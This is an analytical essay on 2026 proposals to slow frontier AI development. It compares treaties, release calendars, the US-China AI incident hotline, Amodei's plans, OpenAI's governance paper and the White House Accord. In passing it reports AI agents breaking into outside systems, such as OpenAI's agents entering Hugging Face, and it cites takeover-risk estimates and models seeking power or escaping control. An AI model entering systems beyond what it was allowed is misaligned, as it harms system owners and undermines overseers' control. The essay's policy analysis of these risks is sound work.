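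Scher and colleagues want the treaty to cover every country because a halt by only some would not last. They estimated in 2025 that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China both stopped, developers elsewhere would probably reach their level in a couple of years.

An earlier design, *Keep the Future Human* (2023), combines a limit on computation with international safety standards. An international agency would set the limit in agreement with member countries and could lower it as methods improved. Developers of large models below the limit would still have to meet the standards.

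### A slower calendar of releases

START, the 1991 nuclear treaty, and its successors reduced weapons over years instead of all at once. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes the same approach for AI. Companies would agree on a minimum gap between frontier releases and lengthen it after each one, for example by two weeks, up to perhaps 24 weeks. A company that now releases a model every six weeks would wait eight weeks, then ten, and so on. Its next nine releases would take 144 weeks instead of 54.

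Anyone could check the dates, and if one company broke the agreement, the others could shorten their gaps again. Chinese companies might join because a few weeks' delay matters less to a company that is already months behind. They might also join because a slower American frontier would be easier to catch, though American companies might refuse for the same reason.

The calendar requires the least of its members and probably slows research the least, because a developer could build several generations of models in private and release only the last. The public would then see fewer but larger jumps in capability.

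| | Plan A | Treaty by Scher and colleagues | Release calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Capability, under a ceiling that rises over time | Training compute, unmonitored chips and some research | How often companies release frontier models |
| Who checks | Each country audits the other's data centres | American and Chinese inspectors, a technical body and intelligence services | The public, possibly with government reporting rules |
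| What follows a breach | Destruction of chips added since the deal | Sanctions, then sabotage or force | Other companies speed up again |

### Shared standards and the September hotline

Countries can cooperate on safety standards more easily than on pace. The US becomes safer if it tests whether its models can help someone make biological weapons, even if China doesn't do the same, but it gives up part of its lead if it slows down alone. Governments can therefore share tests before they trust each other. In 2024 a group including the US, Britain, Japan and the European Union set up an international network of AI safety institutes, which has run joint tests of models. China was not a founding member. The network can help governments agree on how to measure a danger, but it can't require companies to slow down.

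The US and China took a smaller step in September. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that officials meeting in New York proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, they also discussed sharing information about risks and giving early warning of threats.

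President Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. *Urgent* (2026), a report from China's state news agency Xinhua, announced a dialogue on AI, with another round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two governments' statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), use almost the same words. The dialogue is to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The White House text refers to "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

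Both commitments concern information, and neither limits training or compute or delays the use of a new model. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

A hotline could still prevent a disaster. If an American company's agents broke into Chinese government computers, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, China might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick call could explain what had happened. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), the two countries also agreed to speed up work on communications for military crises. But a government can warn only about incidents it knows of, and OpenAI was slow to notice the Hugging Face break-in. The hotline would work better if American law required companies to report such incidents within hours.

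The contacts might also make it easier to discuss limits, once officials have handled a few incidents together. Scher and colleagues recommend hotlines as preparation for their treaty. So far neither government has said that the contacts are meant to lead to limits.

### What Chinese officials have said

The Chinese government reacted badly to the September calls for a slower pace. The Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition", and Beijing said the calls came from a "Cold War playbook". It had some reason to suspect a plan to keep China behind, since Amodei called for a slowdown and warned against a Chinese lead in the same essay. Elsewhere, Anthropic has argued for tighter export controls and suggested that democracies would be most likely to engage China successfully on safety after defending their lead in compute.

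The criticism targeted American motives, and Chinese officials acknowledge the danger. During the visit Xi said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity. China's national framework for AI safety, which a government standards committee published in 2024, lists the possibility of AI seeking power and escaping human control.

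These statements leave open whether China would accept a limit on its own companies. A government can worry about losing control of AI and respond with safety standards, as China has in its framework, without slowing development. It can also want a slowdown but refuse terms that would keep it permanently in second place. The United States would test China's position much better by offering to limit both countries equally than by calling for a slowdown while denying China chips.

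### Is a domestic slowdown enough?

Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two. With a six-month lead, even one year is possible only if Chinese progress also slows, as calculated above. That progress might slow if American companies stopped leaking their methods and export controls held. Gaining two years would take either a lot of luck or an agreement with China. Amodei also wants international coordination, but he rarely mentions it in his November essay.

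Lifland reads the essay as implying that the US could make the risk very small with little help from abroad, and he disagrees. He thinks making the risk that small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, so the US would probably need an international deal. In the AI Futures Project's August example, which Gan adapted, a well-run American system that stayed ahead of China would still leave about a 40% chance of an AI takeover, down from 75% at full speed. These figures are illustrative, but anyone who accepts something like them would consider a purely domestic slowdown worthwhile but still far too dangerous.

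The underlying disagreement is about how long alignment will take. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve it in a decade alone, but thinks they might need only a few more years once they had many trustworthy AI researchers as capable as people. Scher and colleagues consider it reckless to rely on such help, because the first models able to provide it might be misaligned. Amodei expects current methods, applied carefully, to achieve much more in a short time.

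The two sides agree more on what the US should do first. In Plan A, an international deal comes before serious domestic regulation, but Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. The AI Futures Project hopes China might follow voluntarily, and thinks the experience would be useful in a later agreement even if it didn't. The US could also start sooner, since it would not need to agree on auditors with China.

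Lifland wants this first step to be a pause in AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious. The US would then try hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the US resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. Amodei opposes a pause, and what he proposes now is fairly close to Lifland's fallback.

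## What the main proposals and commitments of 2026 ask for

A clause in an AI proposal usually does one of four things: it limits pace, sets a safety standard, lets somebody check on a company, or prepares the tools for a decision that governments or companies may make later. In their July statement, the employees asked only for such tools. Amodei's essays, OpenAI's policy papers and the accord that six companies signed at the White House mix the four types. Most of the firm promises so far are about checking on companies, while most of the clauses about pace wouldn't bind anyone without a law.

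### Amodei's three steps in September

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the industry must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of AI models. A few paragraphs later he defined pacing more narrowly, as taking adequate time for safety work. The first statement is a call for a limit on pace and the second is a call for a safety standard, so careful readers could disagree about which he wanted.

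Amodei's first step, embedded evaluators, is a form of checking. Anthropic immediately committed to this step and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies, but it had not promised any particular slowdown for the evaluators to verify. METR did measure Anthropic's speed that autumn, but the duties Amodei listed for evaluators all concern safety, so another company could adopt them all without letting an outsider measure its speed.

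In the second step, companies in democratic countries would adopt "common safety standards" and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Whether those limits would restrict pace depends on what "unchecked" means. If it means progress that no evaluator has reviewed, a company could avoid the limit by letting evaluators review its work, and the clause would function as a standard. If it means runaway progress, the limit would also apply to audited companies. Shared standards carry less antitrust risk than agreements to slow down, so companies could begin with the standards and address pace later.

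In the third step, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones and take seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance. Amodei's summary of the step doesn't specify what they would have to comply with. In November he restated the step as coordination with China "on AI safety" while keeping export controls, and he praised the new incident hotline. The two governments could do all of that without limiting pace.

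Amodei didn't insist on a particular order for the three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and expected some to be much harder than others. The easiest step sets no limits, so a company could complete it without delaying any models.

### The five principles of November

By the end of November, Amodei had separated the two kinds of policy. He offered an "early outline of possible frontier AI legislation" with five principles. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes each one. The table sorts the principles by how each would affect a model that everyone agreed was safe.

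| Principle | Kind of policy | What happens to a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment whenever a company begins training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Standard and checking | It goes ahead once the company has done the assessment |
| Mandatory outside testing, with a government power to block | Standard and checking | It goes ahead once it has passed |
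| Embedded evaluators at every frontier company | Checking | It goes ahead |
| A speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement | Pace limit | It waits before it may help build later models |
| A moderated rate of progress across the industry | Pace limit | It may have to wait, depending on how fast the industry has moved |

The testing principle is the strictest of the standards, because officials could stop training and internal use as well as sales.

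As Stanton describes the proposal, the evaluators would have "roughly employee-like access" to a company's safety practices and risk controls. Enforcing the two pace limits would also require someone to see the chip records and know which model did which research. If Congress put only the evaluator principle into a bill, the evaluators might have no right to that evidence.

Amodei wants his speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but the waiting period he suggests as one possible method would only slow it. Under a 60-day wait, a company could still hand all its research over to AI, as long as it used an older model. To prevent that, a law would have to require people to keep making some of the decisions, which is a safety standard and has little to do with speed.

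The industry-wide rate raises a different problem, because someone has to divide it among the companies. Suppose company A scores 100 on some index of capability, company B scores 94, and lawmakers allow a gain of 10 points a year. If the limit applies to the industry's best score, A must stop at 110, and B can catch up. If it applies to each company separately, A must stop at 110 and B at 104. The frontier moves equally far in both cases, but A would fight hard against the first rule because it could lose its lead. Stanton reports no figure for the rate and no method of measuring it.

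Amodei is more specific about slowing China. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei's requests on China amount to three bills (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security), none of which would slow American companies.

Anthropic's 14-day wait and its delayed training run limit pace and are in force, but they apply only to Anthropic, which can end them whenever it likes. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe that nobody could do so safely, but he gave no test for deciding this.

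Amodei hopes that voluntary measures will spread through what he calls a Race to the Top. When a recruit picks Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies soon take more interest in the practice. Embedded evaluators could plausibly spread this way, since they demand little of a company. A six-week delay is less likely to spread, because companies that don't copy it gain six weeks. Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate", so he thinks spreading them doesn't justify the extra speed.

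### OpenAI's statements

OpenAI endorsed a slower pace in July and again in September, but didn't propose a rate. By early December, Mowshowitz had titled a section of an essay "OpenAI Also Wants to Pace".

Its most detailed plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, consists mostly of checking. This includes the CAISI evaluation, which a model would have to undergo but not pass. The clause on measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement would give lawmakers better evidence if they later chose to limit the pace of development.

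OpenAI still aims to automate AI research by 2028. A company can pursue such a goal and, without contradiction, support a rule that would delay both itself and its rivals.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, President Trump signed an accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets them out, the companies' commitments come in four layers:

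1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
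4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices.

None of these clauses limits the rate of development. They set no compute cap, waiting period or maximum rate of improvement, and they do not require a company to stop training while it fixes a problem. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". On the day OpenAI's president signed the accord, the company announced a large set of products meant to make AI more persistent, capable and independent, and this was compatible with the terms.

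Of the demands in the four layers, only the hacking clause specifies how a model must behave. Three signatories had already fallen short of it. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering outside systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. On a strict reading, a company that could not guarantee its agents' behaviour would have to stop running them, which might halt a good deal of research. But the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no legal duty, so a company can choose a milder reading.

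Turning the accord into law would not add a limit on pace either. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote the accord's suggestion that it may in time make sense "to codify these steps into laws and regulations". The steps are the controls and audits, so even if Congress made them all compulsory, a company with good controls could still train models as fast as its chips allowed.

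The board committee addresses a real weakness. The same day, Basu reports, the New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A committee of independent directors would have been another place to take those warnings. Because boards can overrule executives, this layer has the best chance of slowing a company down, but only if the directors want to slow it.

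The accord left open who would enforce it. Rugaber and colleagues report that Trump said about ten people would form a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would name someone to oversee the agreement. On 3 December, the White House said the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

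Companies therefore have to hire auditors a month before the deadline for the standards those auditors would most naturally apply. A company can also meet the December deadline by signing a contract, even if no audit has taken place. These are sensible first dates for a new system, and far more definite than a promise to meet regularly, but they set no timetable for model development.

### The documents side by side

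| Document | What it limits | Who is bound | How anyone checks | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's September plan | Possibly the rate of "unchecked" progress | Anthropic, for embedded evaluators only | Embedded evaluators | A rate, and agreement from other companies and governments |
| Amodei's November principles | Use of new models in AI research, and the industry's rate of progress | Nobody until Congress passes a law | Government or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | A bill, a measure of the industry's rate, and access to chip records |
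| Anthropic's own measures | Use of its new models in research for 14 days, and the start of one training run | Anthropic, by choice | Not settled in public | An outside power to enforce or extend them |
| OpenAI's governance plan | Nothing directly | Nobody until Congress passes a law | CAISI, certified assessors and yearly auditors | A rate at which officials should act, and a power to block |
| White House Accord, with the December deadlines | Nothing about pace | Six companies, morally | Internal teams, outside auditors and board committees | Minimum standards, penalties and any limit on pace |

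Amodei's three September steps contain four clauses, because the middle step has two. His five November principles, the accord's four layers, its regular meetings and its suggestion of later laws bring the total to 15. At most three of the 15 limit pace, and none of those three binds anyone yet. Splitting the clauses differently would change the total, but companies would still have accepted the checking and left the limits for later.

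### What the confusion has done

In June 2026, Anthropic published an essay about recursive self-improvement. Scientific American called its proposal a "call for a pause". In a commentary in *The Capitalist's Conscience*, saanyaojha describes a more limited request, for the option to slow down or pause in a way that other companies and countries could verify, rather than for everyone to pause now.

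The description mattered because Anthropic kept training models. Anyone who thought the company had called for a pause could reasonably find that hypocritical. Sceptics in the magazine's article saw the call as a way to draw regulators' attention to the frontier while Anthropic raced towards it, and the computer scientist Mark Riedl complained of a "hype train". They could have been just as suspicious of a request for an option to pause, since Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public a few days earlier. But they would have had to argue that the tools were useless or self-serving, because Anthropic's continued training would have proved very little.

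The September headlines overstated the commitments in a similar way. Berkowitz's account of the day the company heads endorsed a slower pace was titled *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, but Amodei's firm commitment that day was to let evaluators in. The subscribers' antitrust lawsuit followed within a week. The plaintiffs would have had much less to quote if the leaders had announced a common plan for audits and said nothing about slowing, so mixing audits with slowing probably added to the companies' legal risk.

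Readers of the news on 30 September could get opposite impressions of the White House Accord. The headline of *كواليس الاتفاق.. ترامب يُكبّل «الذكاء الخارق» بـ 4 طبقات للرقابة* (2026), in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, says that Trump "shackles" super intelligence with four layers of oversight, and the summary describes an effort to control accelerating leaps. Basu had summarised the same four layers as an instruction to press ahead. The Arabic headline has some basis, because oversight can restrain how a company builds a model, but nothing in the four layers would limit a leap in capability by a company whose controls worked.

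Critics make the opposite mistake when they assume every testing rule would slow the whole industry. David Sacks's warning about a "DMV for AI" applies far better to a slow agency that must approve every release than to a short test.

Confusion doesn't fully explain Sacks's position, though. When the six companies promised to hire outside auditors, he praised them for "accepting responsibility" for safety. He seems to object mainly to government power, and to accept the same kind of checking when companies volunteer for it. Explaining the difference between a test and a pace limit more clearly might not change his mind.

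Supporters of pacing can be too quick to count other safety measures as progress toward it. In November, Amodei said that Anthropic had carried out the first step of his three-step plan for building AI more carefully, and that the White House Accord "advocated similar steps across the industry". The accord does ask for outside assessment, but it accepts an auditor who examines a company's controls, whereas Amodei had asked for evaluators with continuing access like an employee's. Neither kind of assessment slows a company by itself.

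Amodei told reporters at the signing that the accord was only "a start", and two months later he proposed binding limits. He also wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single defector could put the public at risk. Confusing safety standards with pacing is more dangerous among officials who would like the matter closed, because they can point to the accord's audits when asked what they have done about speed.

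### The case for keeping them together

Some of the vagueness is useful, because people who want different things could all sign a statement about pacing, and a precise text would have lost some of them. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety. For him, a pause means stepping on the brakes, while pacing means not fitting a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least unless people can turn it off. On this view, a company can pace by carrying on at today's speed. Amodei wants a slower rate than that, and others would settle for tools to use if needed. A precise text would first have to say how to measure the speed limit, and one person who replied to Eth admitted having no idea how to do that.

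A package of audits and pace limits might also win more votes than either part alone. Suppose that of 100 legislators, 40 want only audits, 20 want only a pace limit, 15 want both and 25 want neither. Audits alone get 55 votes and a pace limit alone gets 35. The package gets 75, enough to override a presidential veto, if everyone who wants one part will tolerate the other, but only 15 if nobody will. So combining them gains votes only if legislators value the part they want more than they dislike the other.

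Judging by 2026, supporters of a slower pace generally seem more willing to accept standards alone than opponents of a slowdown are to accept limits on pace. Amodei, who wanted a slower pace, signed an accord that contained only audits and standards. Trump rejected a slowdown in September and signed the same accord later that month. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The coalition became much wider once the clauses about pace were gone, and the signatories included Nvidia, which sells the chips that a compute cap would restrict.

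The White House acted 17 days after the calls for a slowdown, and that timing fits two explanations. A defender of combining a slowdown with safety standards could argue that the White House would not have acted without those calls, which made audits look moderate. But Basu calls the accord Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far, and Mascellino traces its language on hacking to the companies' own disclosures. Those failures might have produced an accord even if nobody had mentioned pace. Either way, Trump could tell the two policies apart and signed the one he preferred, which also weakens the claim that talk of slowing down spoils the chances of safety standards.

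Congress will provide a better test in 2027. Democrats take control of both houses in January and have promised to make AI a priority. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor whom Stanton interviewed, expects them to focus on managing national security risks and on AI that can break into banks and governments. She thinks some Republicans may join them. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the president to veto anything they pass. The priorities Parthasarathy describes are mostly matters for safety standards. Lawmakers who also want to limit the pace of AI training could add a limit to such a bill, but they would first need to know whether the addition would gain the bill more votes than it lost.

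The other argument for combining the two is that pacing can't begin without auditors. This is largely right for compute caps and waiting periods, because rivals won't trust a company's own account of its chips. But an auditor hired to check controls against biological misuse may never look at how much compute goes to research. METR could measure Anthropic's speed only because it saw internal records, and the accord, as reported, doesn't ask companies to open such records.

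There is also little evidence yet that audits lead to slower development. Anthropic delayed a training run about eleven weeks after admitting evaluators, but Amodei had wanted both from the start, so the evaluators may have had nothing to do with the delay. OpenAI paused training in July because of a break-in, before outsiders had investigated it. Companies have slowed down after alarming incidents or because their leaders already believed in doing so, but none has yet slowed down because an auditor told it to.

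The minimum standards due on 31 January could strengthen the argument with little extra effort. If they require companies to log how they divide their compute and which models help with AI research, the new auditors will learn to check those logs before any limit depends on them, and Congress could later add a cap or a waiting period to a system that already works. If the standards cover only security, monitoring and misuse, companies will have better safety controls, but any government that wants to limit the pace will have to build its own system of checks, probably in a hurry.
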